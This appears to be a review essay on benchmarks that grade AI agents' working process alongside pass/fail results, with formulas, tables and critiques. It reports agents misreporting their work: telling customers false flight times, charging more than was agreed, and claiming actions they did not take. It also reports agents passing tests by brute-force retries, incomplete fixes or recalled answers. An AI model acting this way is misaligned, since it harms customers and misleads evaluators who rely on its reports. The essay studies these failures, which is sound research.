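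The next stage combines passing runs of each task into a reference, a branching graph called a prefix tree acceptor. The first run forms a single chain of steps. A second run shares the chain as long as its steps are equivalent and branches off where they differ, so each path from start to finish is one known solution. Two steps are equivalent if, for example, they read overlapping lines of the same file or make similar searches with different tools. Sahoo and colleagues merge five runs per task and never include the run they are scoring.

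### The four signals

Structure, the first signal, measures how well the run follows the closest path in the graph. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the path's steps that the run makes in order and the share of the run's steps that match the path. A run that makes all six steps of a path in order, plus two others, has shares of 1.00 and 0.75 and scores 86 out of 100.

Coverage is the share of all steps in the graph that the run matches, in any order. Each step of the run can match only one step in the graph, which puts short runs at a disadvantage. The merged graph for one task in the plotting library matplotlib has 359 steps, so a nine-step run could cover at most 2.5% of it.

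Coherence looks only at the sequence of labels:

coherence = forward moves / (forward moves + backtracks) × (1 − blind retries / all transitions)

Going from exploration to implementation is a forward move, and going from verification back to exploration is a backtrack. A blind retry repeats much the same action after it has failed. A run with six forward moves, two backtracks, four transitions within a stage and four blind retries has a coherence of 6/8 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.5.

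This formula penalizes some good debugging. An agent that runs the failing test, reads the code, fixes it and runs the test again makes one backtrack and two forward moves, so its coherence is 0.67. It would score 1 if it skipped the first test.

The last signal, timing, compares the mix of labels in each third of the run with the mix in the reference. The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no labels in common. The timing score is 1 minus the average of the three divergences, so divergences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give 0.4.

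The combined score runs from 0 to 100:

f = 0.20 × structure + 0.15 × coverage + 0.30 × (100 × coherence) + 0.35 × (100 × timing)

If the run above also has a structure score of 60 and a coverage score of 70, then f = 12 + 10.5 + 15 + 14 = 51.5.

### A second formula for the quality tiers

The label "Lucky Pass" doesn't come from f. Sahoo and colleagues assign it with a different score:

q = 0.25 × path coverage + 0.25 × (100 × coherence) + 0.18 × (100 × stage completeness) + 0.12 × (100 × workflow similarity) + 0.10 × structure + 0.10 × outcome

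Path coverage is the share of the closest path that the run matches. Stage completeness is the share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once. Workflow similarity measures how closely the order of stages in the run matches the order in the reference. The outcome is 100 for a pass and 0 for a failure, so passing adds 10 points. Suppose the example run covers 70% of its closest path, matches three of four stages and has a workflow similarity of 0.5. It gets 65.5 if it passes and 55.5 if it fails.

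A passing run is rated Ideal if it scores at least 70 points, Solid if it scores at least 47 but less than 70, and Lucky if it scores less than 47. Passing earns 10 points, so a passing run needs 37 other points to be rated Solid. The paper describes the 70-point cut-off as a reporting convention. The 47-point cut-off comes from a pilot study, in which a cut-off of 46.4 on f best separated passing from failing runs. Sahoo and colleagues rounded this up to 47 and applied it to q.

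The two scales are not interchangeable, though, because timing has the largest weight in f and doesn't appear in q, while q includes the outcome. A threshold that works on one scale has no particular meaning on the other, so the share of Lucky Passes depends on a threshold that nobody has calibrated for the score it is applied to.

### How many passes were lucky

With these cut-offs, 229 of the 1,136 passing runs were Ideal (20.2%), 785 were Solid (69.1%) and 122 were Lucky (10.7%). The models differed widely:

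| Model | Lucky share of passes | Pass rate (rank) | Mean q of passing runs (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7% | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 19.4% | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.2% | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 15.3% | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6% | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) |
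| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) |

All eight models change rank. GPT-4o rises five places, but it solved few tasks, and these may have been the easy ones. Sahoo and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparison on the 22 tasks that every model had solved at least once, and the order by quality stayed the same. When they averaged q over all of a model's runs, including failures, GPT-4o came fourth, behind Opus 4.6. Some of that drop comes from the points for passing, since without them GPT-4o is still third.

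A model might score well because the reference graphs include its own runs, so the researchers rebuilt the graphs with and without runs by the model being scored. Leaving those runs out lowered the quality scores of seven models, by at most 3.8 points, and changed the ranks of only the top three. But when the rebuilt graphs could include runs by any model, Opus 4.5 ranked first by quality, as it does by pass rate. The finding that every model's rank changes between pass rate and quality therefore depends on which runs are in the graphs. The rise of GPT-4o and the fall of Opus 4.6 appear in both versions.

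The overall rate of Lucky passes also depends on the references. It was 10.7% with the original references and 8.3% when they were rebuilt without the scored model's runs.

### What people checked

The paper's human study tested AgentLens's action labels. Five software engineers and two language models each labelled 200 steps as exploration, implementation, verification or orchestration, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.933. They reached a consensus on 192 steps, and AgentLens's rules gave the same label on 93.8% of these. Only eight of the 192 were implementation steps, so the study provides little evidence about how well the rules label edits.

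These figures support the labels, but AgentLens seems to slightly overstate how much checking an agent did. The published error rates imply that the rules labeled nine steps as verification that the annotators had labeled as something else, and missed only one real verification step. The text of the paper, however, describes the opposite tendency.

Neither the main text nor the appendices report any human judgement of whether a run was well conducted or whether a Lucky Pass looked lucky. Sahoo and colleagues also sort the Lucky Passes into five types by automatic rules alone. The kappa of 0.933 can't support the tiers, because two engineers could agree on every label in a run and still disagree about whether it was good work. A modest study would help a good deal if it had engineers read pairs of passing runs on the same task, without seeing the scores, and say which one they would rather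 have had from a colleague.

### Passing as the criterion

Without human ratings, the score f can only be checked against whether each run passed. It separates passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.766 on the main set. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to maximize AUROC on 278 pilot runs, where it reached 0.755, and kept them fixed for the main set. The result therefore held on new runs, which counts in the score's favour.

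The AUROC is awkward evidence for this score, since AgentLens is meant to find differences that the test result misses, and a score that predicted the result perfectly would find none. The paper treats the AUROC as a sanity check, which is reasonable because a measure of process unrelated to success would be hard to interpret. But one would expect many scores, including poor ones, to be modestly related to success, and this one in particular because it compares runs with earlier successes.

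Matching each run to the single most similar passing run is simpler and also predicts success better, with an AUROC of 0.805. The researchers reply that this method gives only a similarity score, while the merged graph shows where a run diverged from the known solutions and which steps it wasted. That is a good reason for an engineer to prefer the graph as a diagnostic tool, but it doesn't make the graph's score a better measure.

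The ablations, which remove parts of the score to see whether they matter, also use passing as the criterion. Dropping timing lowers the AUROC by 0.037, coherence by 0.031, coverage by 0.024 and structure by 0.016. Shifting any weight by 0.05 lowers it by at most 0.006. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that all four signals are necessary. But they ran these tests on the same pilot runs they had used to optimize the weights, so removing a signal was very unlikely to improve the result.

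AgentLens also reports that only the combined score separates passes from failures significantly (p = 0.0017). Coherence alone has an AUROC of 0.728, with a p-value of 0.603. These p-values can't come from all 1,815 runs, because an AUROC of 0.728 on that many would be highly significant. The tests must use far fewer data points, so they are weak evidence that the signals work only in combination.

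The choice of five runs per reference has weaker support than the choice of weights. In the pilot, the AUROC was 0.749 with two runs, fell to 0.670 with four and rose to 0.777 with five. It was higher still with six and seven, but the researchers dismiss those values because many graphs became too large to score and only the easier cases remained. At five runs, they had already lost 10 of 41 cases because the graphs were too large.

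The data that Sahoo and colleagues released may provide a better criterion. They cover 1,815 runs of eight models on 47 tasks, or nearly five attempts per model and task on average. If a Lucky Pass really involves luck, a model that gets one should fail its other attempts at the same task more often than a model that gets a Solid pass. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Lucky, wasteful or just different

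The five types of Lucky Pass have rather little in common:

| Type | Runs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | A fix within eight steps and no verification |
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | Retries and loops until an attempt works |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | A partial fix that the tests accept |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | Long, unfocused reading, all by GPT-4.1 |
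| Divergent but valid | 15 | A coherent solution unlike the references |

Brute force is closest to what people ordinarily mean by luck, while excessive exploration is mostly waste. In one case, GPT-4.1 fixed a single line of the web framework Django and ran the relevant tests at step 43. The tests passed, but it went on reading the same directories for another 57 steps. The run used 2.6 million tokens, but the agent had test results showing that its fix worked.

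The paper describes the 15 divergent runs, 12.3% of the total, as valid solutions. In one, GPT-5.2-Codex reproduced a bug in the documentation tool Sphinx, fixed it and verified the fix, but the run matched only 11.3% of its reference and scored 37. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that excluding these runs lowers the Lucky rate from 10.7% to 9.4% without changing the models' ranking. They add that about 53% of all passing runs take an unusual route, and that the behavioural signals keep these from being classed as Lucky.

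Some of the 41 "incomplete" fixes may also be valid alternatives. Those runs match 16.7% of their references on average, as expected of either a partial fix or a different one. The rules don't test the patch to tell the two apart.

Signs of a chaotic process are, unexpectedly, more common in Ideal runs than in Lucky ones. Regression loops occur in 47.6% of Ideal runs and 18.0% of Lucky ones, and blind retries in 44.5% and 39.3%. According to the paper, this is because Ideal runs are often longer, which leaves more room for such patterns. But blind retries waste more steps in Lucky runs, at 11.4 per instance compared with 2.7 in Ideal ones. Nearly all Lucky Passes (99.2%) left the known solutions early, and AgentLens flags 94.3% of them for missing verification. However, 65 of the 122 Lucky Passes contain some verification, so the flag presumably means that the run did less of it than the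 reference.

One task, an issue in the Python library Requests, accounts for 16 of the 122 Lucky Passes. In two of its passing runs, the agent never edited the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a script to reproduce the bug, and GPT-4.1 read and searched for 34 steps. SWE-bench tests are supposed to fail on the unchanged code, so either these tests pass without a fix or the logs are missing an edit. If the tests pass without a fix, the problem is with the benchmark, and calling the runs lucky hides that problem.

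In *Agent Trajectories as Evidence for Software Quality Assurance*, Ullrich, Siebert and colleagues (2026) propose using trajectories more cautiously, to pick out the decisions a reviewer should examine. They do so because a trajectory alone can't establish that a decision was justified or an outcome acceptable. AgentLens is well suited to this use because it shows the step at which a run differed from the known solutions.

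### Errors in the tests

The test results are unreliable, which affects both the AUROC and the references. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in at least 59.4% of the problems, mostly in the tests.

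In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which wasn't named in the problem description, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, so the rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed ones make up about 16% of the 500 problems, and the 362 outside the sample were not audited. AgentLens avoids some of the flawed problems because it uses only tasks with at least five passing runs, which excludes those that are nearly impossible to pass. But where a test rejects some correct fixes, a careful run may fail, and this counts as an error in the score even if the score rated the process accurately.

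Tests can also be too weak. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix, and *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) warns that these may miss other functions that a patch breaks. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, generated additional tests and ran them on 11,041 passing patches from leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.78%). The top agent's success rate fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, dropping the agent to fifth place. In one Django task, 25 patches that failed to convert a password to text had still passed because the original test only tried passwords that were already text.

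Language models wrote the new tests, so the tests could have the same fault OpenAI found and reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by loosening tests tied to one implementation. If their figure is roughly right, some of the runs AgentLens builds its references from contain wrong patches, and some Ideal passes may too. Running the stronger tests on the 41 "incomplete" fixes would show how many are really incomplete.

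AgentLens also can't detect whether an agent is recalling a fix it has seen before. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for certain tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word from an issue in the astronomy library Astropy that is also one of the AgentLens tasks. An agent that remembers a fix would still score very well if it searched the code, made the edit and ran the tests in the approved order. Recall might also explain some of the short, unverified passes. Opus 4.6 produced 17 of these, but OpenAI's audit didn't test that model.

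OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks as well.

### ClawTrack: two thresholds for a pass

AgentLens adds a quality label without changing the pass mark, whereas *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the pass mark. The ClawTrack benchmark has 320 office and everyday tasks, such as reconciling sales records or planning a trip, in which agents use simulated services. A run passes only if it scores at least 0.75 for the result and at least 0.60 for the process.

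The task score is 0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from tool errors. An unsafe action sets it to zero, so a success that breaks the safety rules doesn't count. For the process score, a judge rates every turn on four qualities, using a marking guide written for that task:

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification)

The process score is the average of the scores for all turns. In one run, an agent had to find the volume of a fish bag in a university paper. On its third turn it opened an irrelevant page, and the judge gave it 0.3 for goal alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for use of information and 0.5 for verification. The turn scored 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. The other five turns scored between 0.63 and 0.94, so the average was 0.662 and the run passed. Without the detour, the average would have been 0.78.

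Goal alignment multiplies everything else, so a single misdirected turn lowers the score much more in a short run than in a long one. The process threshold seems to affect the rankings. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a higher average task score than Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.676 against 0.640), but it passes 18.9% of tasks at least once in three attempts, while Gemini passes 37.1%. Wu and colleagues report that the double threshold filters out 21.2% lucky passes, presumably meaning 21.2% of the runs that would otherwise pass. They don't explain why they set the process threshold at 0.60, and a different value would change that percentage.

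ClawTrack has better evidence than AgentLens that its scores match human judgment. Three experts rated the quality of 50 turns using the same marking guides as the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.912 with the experts' average, and a kappa of 0.851. But the sample is small and covers only single turns, so it doesn't establish that people would call a whole run lucky when its average falls below 0.60. The judge also generated most of the marking guides from 40 sets written by experts, and it is one of the models tested, with the highest average process score on tasks without images. Favouritism is unlikely to explain much of that result, because three other judges gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.81 between pairs.

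The process score correlates with task success at 0.466. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that it measures something related to success but distinct from it, although random error in the ratings would also lower the correlation. They also conclude that verification is the main weakness of current agents. The scoring may account for part of that finding. In the fish-bag example, verification defaults to 0.5 on every turn but the last, so the average over a long run stays near 0.5 whatever the agent does at the end.

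### Do high-scoring runs make better training examples?

Developers often train agents to imitate successful runs. If a process score identifies better work, a model trained on high-scoring successes should outperform one trained on successes picked at random. Sahoo and colleagues suggest this test for AgentLens but leave it to future work.

Wu and colleagues ran it for ClawTrack with 5,000 runs in each group and three model sizes. The share of tasks passed at least once in three attempts was 10 to 19 points higher with the high-scoring runs. But that measure includes the process threshold, so it partly rewards the models for imitating what the judge scores highly. The average task score is better evidence, and it also rose, from 0.326 to 0.410 for the smallest model and from 0.551 to 0.637 for the largest.

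Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on coding agents in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, using a score computed without a judge or reference solutions. The score depends partly on whether the agent narrows its search to fewer files and whether its stated intention matches its next action. From one model's successful runs, they took three groups of 1,024 with a similar mix of tasks: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring and a random sample. Models trained on the highest-scoring runs solved more SWE-bench Verified tasks than models trained on either other group.

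This is a kind of predictive evidence that AgentLens lacks, but it doesn't show which feature of the runs helped. The high-scoring runs averaged 34 steps, the random ones 41 and the low-scoring ones 53. An obvious fault, such as a repeated failing command, appeared in 64% of the low-scoring runs and 1% of the high-scoring ones. Comparing the high-scoring runs with runs chosen only for being short and free of such faults would show whether the rest of the score adds anything.

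## SeekBench and related scores: checking an agent's reasoning against its evidence

A search agent answers a question by querying a search engine, reading the results and writing short passages of reasoning in between. AgentLens doesn't assess these passages, but a grader can check them against the documents the agent has retrieved. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeekBench, a benchmark built around this check. Its Reasoning Quality Index is the share of an agent's reasoning steps that the retrieved evidence supports. The index therefore measures what Lee and Hockenmaier call groundedness, which is one aspect of sound written steps.

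Shao and colleagues applied the index to six agents. Two were Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with and without a few examples in its prompt. The other four had learned to search by reinforcement learning, in which good answers earn rewards. The agents produced 28,493 runs on seven sets of factual questions. The researchers dropped questions that agents could answer without searching, because the models had probably learned those answers in training.

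### How the index works

A judge labels each reasoning step 1 if the evidence supports all its factual claims and 0 if not. For run i, with T reasoning steps, the index is the average of the labels G:

RQI_i = (G_1 + G_2 + … + G_T) / T

An agent's index is the average of RQI_i over all its runs, so a run with two reasoning steps counts as much as a run with twenty.

The judge also sorts the steps into three types. In synthesis the agent draws a conclusion from search results, in planning it decides what to do next, and in state assessment it takes stock of what it knows. A separate label, the evidence state, describes the search results. They get one point for being clear and one for seeming to contain enough to answer the query, so the state runs from 0 to 2. The index of a run is then a sum over the three states:

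RQI_i = Σ (share of steps in state k) × (share of those steps that are supported)

Suppose an agent has to find out where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born:

| Step | What the agent writes | Type | Evidence state | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "First I need the architect's name." | Planning | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | "The architect was Jørn Utzon." | Synthesis | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | "I don't know yet where Utzon was born." | Assessment | 2 | 0 |
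| 4 | "He studied in Copenhagen, so he was born there." | Synthesis | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | "His biography gives Copenhagen as his birthplace." | Synthesis | 2 | 1 |

The evidence supports two of the five steps, so the run scores 0.4. Synthesis scores 2/3, while planning and assessment score 0. The whole score comes from evidence state 2, which contributes 3/5 × 2/3 = 0.4.

Only step 4 is bad reasoning. Steps 1 and 3 get 0 because the judge's instructions treat a step without a factual claim as unsupported and require near-verbatim support for any claim. Even with a better fourth step, this run could score at most 0.6. Requiring near-verbatim support also discourages inference. If one page says that Utzon was born in April 1918 and another that he won the design competition in January 1957, it follows that he was 38 when he won. A judge following the instructions would reject that step because neither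 page states his age at the time.

On the other hand, "The Opera House opened in 1973" would count as supported if it appeared in a search result, even though it doesn't help find a birthplace. An agent could score 1 by copying a single line from the results after each search and writing nothing else. Plans and admissions of ignorance lower the score, so caution alone isn't enough to score 1.

The evidence state has a similar weakness because it depends on the latest query, not the original question. At step 3 the state is 2 because the results name the architect, but the agent still doesn't know where he was born. SeekBench's calibration score treats state 2 as the moment to answer, so it would count this agent's further searching as a mistake.

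### Agreement on the labels

Three experts labelled 190 runs, with more than 1,800 steps, in three rounds. Shao and colleagues dropped or merged labels for which the experts' kappa was below 0.5, reducing the number of labels from twelve to eight. With the final scheme, the experts' overall kappa was 0.811. GPT-4.1-mini labelled the full set of runs, and its kappa with the experts was 0.731.

These figures are good, but they describe the labelling scheme as a whole. Dropping the labels people disagree about raises the average. The judge's 0.731 is also an average over several kinds of label, some of them easy, such as whether a query repeats the previous one. The index depends only on whether a step has support, and the paper doesn't report the judge's agreement on that label separately.

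### How the index relates to correct answers

The prompted Qwen model had the highest index, 0.27, but ranked fourth of six agents on answer quality. Search-R1, one of the agents trained by reinforcement learning, ranked second with an index of only 0.08. Shao and colleagues conclude that this training improves answers without teaching agents to ground their reasoning in evidence.

Part of the gap may come from the labelling rules. Search-R1 scored 0.63 on synthesis steps, so its low overall index suggests that it seldom writes them. All six agents scored below 0.2 on planning. The paper takes the low scores as a sign that the agents struggle to break down complex questions, but a plan with no factual claim gets 0 however good it is.

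The score also depends on the quality of the search results. Most agents scored 0.07 to 0.09 in state 0, where there is little evidence. The prompted Qwen model scored about 0.49 in state 1 and 0.64 in state 2, so its overall index of 0.27 implies that more than half its steps came in state 0. A weak search engine would thus lower an agent's "reasoning quality" score even if the agent reasoned as well as before.

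Shao and colleagues report that the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it. This supports the evidence-state label but does not test the index. In another experiment, which comes closer to testing the index, each trained agent wrote final answers from other agents' search results, without searching further. Search-R1 improved the answers most, by 1.27 points on a 100-point scale. Its synthesis score would predict this result and its overall index would not, but only four agents took part.

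The paper also describes a run that it treats as having a right answer but unsupported reasoning. The question was who won the first Celebrity Big Brother on Channel 5. The agent found a page naming Jack Dee as the winner in 2001, wrote that it needed to clarify which series was meant, and searched again before answering "Jack Dee". Shao and colleagues call this process unsound. However, the 2001 series ran on the BBC and Channel 4, and Channel 5 only took over the programme in 2011. The agent was therefore right to question which series was meant, and the answer marked correct was probably wrong.

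### Whether web agents investigate before they decide

*Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents MIRAGE, a benchmark of 750 tasks in which an agent reviews Wikipedia edits, shop orders and refunds, or Reddit posts. The first page often suggests the wrong decision, and the decisive evidence is elsewhere. A few safe claims would not earn a high score, because the agent's explanation has to cite particular facts that it must first find. Eight models attempted a sample of 115 tasks.

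The investigation score is the share of required pages that the agent visited. The decision score gives full credit for the right action and 0.8 for an acceptable alternative, such as passing a fraudulent order to a human instead of refusing it. For the reasoning score, a judge (DeepSeek-V3.2) sees the required facts and the correct decision, and rates the agent's explanation:

| Score | What the explanation contains |
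|---|---|
| 1.0 | The correct issue, specific evidence and sound logic |
| 0.7–0.9 | The correct issue and part of the evidence |
| 0.4–0.6 | The right direction, without key details |
| 0.1–0.3 | Vague or mostly wrong claims |
| 0.0 | Nothing relevant or correct |

Two experts checked the judge on 100 cases, balanced by domain, difficulty and whether the agent had succeeded. They awarded up to one point each for factual correctness, logical coherence and completeness. Their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.92. With 100 cases, sampling error alone would put the true correlation between about 0.88 and 0.95. But as with the Filtered Reasoning Score, the sample mixed successes with failures and the judge knew the correct answer, so the correlation is weaker evidence that the judge can rank two mediocre explanations.

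Both experts scored 20% of the sample, or about 20 cases, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.87. The main text prints this figure next to the judge's correlation, but it measures only the experts' agreement with each other. As a simplified example, if the experts had sorted the 20 cases into two equally common categories, one disagreement would give a kappa of 0.90 and two would give 0.80. The 95% interval around 0.87 would then run from roughly 0.65 to 1.

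Twenty cases are enough to show that the experts were not scoring at random and that they probably applied the instructions in a similar way. They are too few to distinguish good agreement from excellent agreement, or to establish agreement on rare kinds of failure or within each domain, which would have only about seven cases. Each of the other 80 cases has a single human score, so the correlation there compares the judge with one person's opinion of each case.

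Changing the judge made more difference than one would expect from these figures. Sakib and colleagues had GPT-5.1 score 480 of the explanations and compared the two judges' rankings of the eight models. The correlation was 0.92 on Reddit tasks, 0.68 on Wikipedia and 0.62 on shopping. Each figure is the better of two attempts, so typical agreement is probably lower. An appendix describes a different scoring procedure, exact text matching followed by GPT-4, so it is not entirely clear what the experts validated.

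The study shows that agents often decide correctly without a good explanation. Decision scores exceeded reasoning scores in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and domain, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. In the most extreme category, where agents compared Reddit claims with images, the average reasoning score was 1.5% and the average decision score was 64.2%. The agents received only the text of each page, so they could not see the images and must have relied on other cues. On Wikipedia tasks, hints based on the answer key raised reasoning scores by 4.6 points on average and left decision scores unchanged.

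Most models had an investigation score of about 30% on Wikipedia. An agent that investigated nothing could score nearly the same, because the page that loads automatically is often one of the three or four required pages.

### GroundEval: fixed rules for the evidence path

If the required evidence is known in advance, a program can check the agent's log without a judge. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) proposes such a program. A person first approves a list of the documents the agent must check and those it may not use. The questions cover whether an employee could have known something on a given date (Perspective), whether one event caused another (Counterfactual), and whether an expected event failed to happen (Silence).

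The program scores the answer and the trajectory from 0 to 1 and combines them:

S = (w_a × answer + w_t × trajectory) × (1 − v)²

Here v is the rate of violations, such as opening a file the employee could not access. The answer weight w_a is 0.40 for Perspective, 0.50 for Counterfactual and 0.30 for Silence, and the remaining weight goes to the trajectory.

In one Silence question, the agent wrongly reported that nobody had created a certain page, though according to its log it had never opened that page. Its answer scored 0 and its trajectory 0.273, so the total was 0.70 × 0.273 = 0.191. Two language models had rated the same response 0.90 and 0.85, but they saw only the question and the agent's prose, so they couldn't tell what it had opened. A fair comparison would also give the models the log and the list of required documents.

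Flynt justifies the weights with arguments. In a Silence question, for example, saying "no" is easy, but showing that the answer is warranted is hard. The square is meant to stop an accurate agent from scoring well while breaking access rules. At a violation rate of 50%, it cuts the score to a quarter. The paper offers no data for either choice. It doesn't compare the scores with people's judgements of which runs are worse, or test whether other weights would change the results.

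Under GroundEval's weights, a perfect search with a wrong answer earns 0.70 on a Silence question, while a correct answer with no search earns 0.30. An auditor might accept that ranking, but someone who needs the answer probably wouldn't. GroundEval also reports the search and answer scores separately, and these are easier to defend than the total.

The only test used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 96 questions about a fictional company created by Flynt's own simulator. Access to the company's documents lowered the model's answer score on two of the three kinds of question, from 0.220 to 0.063 on Counterfactual questions and from 0.487 to 0.359 on Silence questions. The model may have searched badly, but faulty questions or a faulty answer key could produce the same pattern, and no human answered the questions for comparison.

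Fixed rules are reliable because they always give the same log the same score, but the rules can be wrong. In a Perspective example, a human-resources employee counts as unable to know about a discussion because her role can't open meeting transcripts. This rule ignores what people hear in meetings. The paper also lists seven access violations in this run, yet the run's published score of 0.230 is what the formula gives with no penalty.

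### Corrupt success: removing passes that break the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, still use a judge but have it look for specific violations. They studied τ-bench, in which an agent follows a written policy while serving airline or shop customers played by another model. An agent can pass by leaving the database in the expected state, even if it misinformed the customer. They call such a pass a "corrupt success". A corrupt success involves at least one identifiable violation, whereas AgentLens identifies Lucky Passes by a low process score.

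Their gated score multiplies the benchmark's result U, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, by six checks that are also 1 or 0:

U′ = U × I_1 × I_2 × I_3 × I_4 × I_5 × I_6

The agent must follow the policy, describe it accurately, do what it claims to have done, report data correctly, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. Failing any one of these requirements reduces the score to 0.

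| Domain and model | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Kimi overtakes Mistral on the retail tasks, while the order on the airline tasks stays the same. The gate affects consistency even more. GPT-5 passed 58% of retail tasks on all four attempts, but only 24% without a violation.

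Some of the violations would matter a great deal to a customer. Mistral obtained consent for a $69 charge and then charged $209, and Kimi told a traveller that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. Other violations are minor, but the gate treats them all the same.

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the three agents. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. They also confirmed 89.3% of 150 randomly chosen assessments. Both checks appear to cover only errors that the judge had flagged, so they can't show how many it missed. If GPT-5 tends to overlook its own kind of mistake, 27% is too low and its lead over the others is too large. People would have to review a sample of the runs it approved to find out.

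Reading the runs also exposed faults in τ-bench. In one run, a simulated customer asked to cancel a ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 refused and offered a new booking for $186. The customer accepted, but her message also contained the signal that ends the conversation, so GPT-5 could not make the booking. It passed because the database was unchanged. If it had made the booking, it would have failed the database check but met the task's written criteria, which only forbade cancelling or changing the old ticket. The task's designers had not allowed for a legitimate new booking.

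GPT-5 had also tried to transfer this customer to a human after she refused, so the run did contain a real violation. The judge also flagged the missing booking, which the paper attributes to the simulator. Yet in a Mistral run, the paper counts the same kind of abrupt ending against the agent. It acknowledges that such endings caused four of the 14 cases in which Mistral's actions didn't match its words.

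Cao and colleagues say that their method can't detect flawed inference that leads to correct behaviour. An agent that misread the refund policy but happened to give the right refund, and told the customer nothing false, would pass all six checks.

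## Altered and unfamiliar tasks: MemoReason, Agent-ScanKit and ARC-AGI-3

An agent can visit the right pages and cite them accurately even if it already knew the answer. Checking its steps may not reveal this, so some researchers change the task to make memory of the original useless. They attribute continued success to reasoning and worse performance to reliance on memory. They want to measure whether success carries over to new problems.

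Suppose a model gets 90% of a set of questions right and 80% of an altered set. Part of the ten-point drop may come from questions the model had answered from memory. The rest may come from mistakes in the altered answer key, or from changes that make the questions harder even for someone who never saw the originals. For example, a made-up name such as "Tarvien Molquesp" breaks into more tokens than "Neil Armstrong", and a model may lose track of it for that reason alone. The drop measures memory only if the altered task is no harder for other reasons, and researchers find this condition the hardest to meet.

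Crediting the remaining 80% to reasoning requires a different assumption, that the alteration leaves no other shortcut. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles may solve the altered ones with a learned routine. That would show little intelligence by Chollet's definition, because the developers had in effect trained the model for the task.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) criticizes an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for failing to keep the difficulty equal. CofCA used different questions for real and fictitious documents, so the questions about fictitious documents may just have been harder.

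### MemoReason: the same questions about invented facts

MemoReason asks the same questions about a text after changing the facts in it. Tighidet and colleagues took the opening sections of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and prepared 12 questions about each. They marked the names, dates and numbers to replace and wrote rules to keep the replacements consistent. For example, if a text reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and lifespans must be realistic. Each document has ten altered versions, which gives 12,000 altered questions to compare with the 1,200 originals.

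In one altered document, a place called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and a new council forms in 1949. The question is how many years passed between the two events. Because Velanthor is fictional, no model can have memorized the answer, 11.

A third of the questions, like this one, have answers that change with the facts. Another third have the same answer in both versions. The rest ask for something the document doesn't contain, so the model should reply that it can't tell. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, rules and questions, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking them. They corrected nearly half of the question-answer pairs.

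The researchers tested nine models, none of which acted as an agent. Each model received a document and one question, and had to answer in a single line without explanation. A program looked for exact matches with the answer key, and a judge decided whether differently worded answers meant the same thing. The judge agreed with a human on all 200 sampled answers, which supports the grading but doesn't test whether the answer key is correct.

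| Model | Accuracy, real facts | Accuracy, invented facts | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 1.06 |

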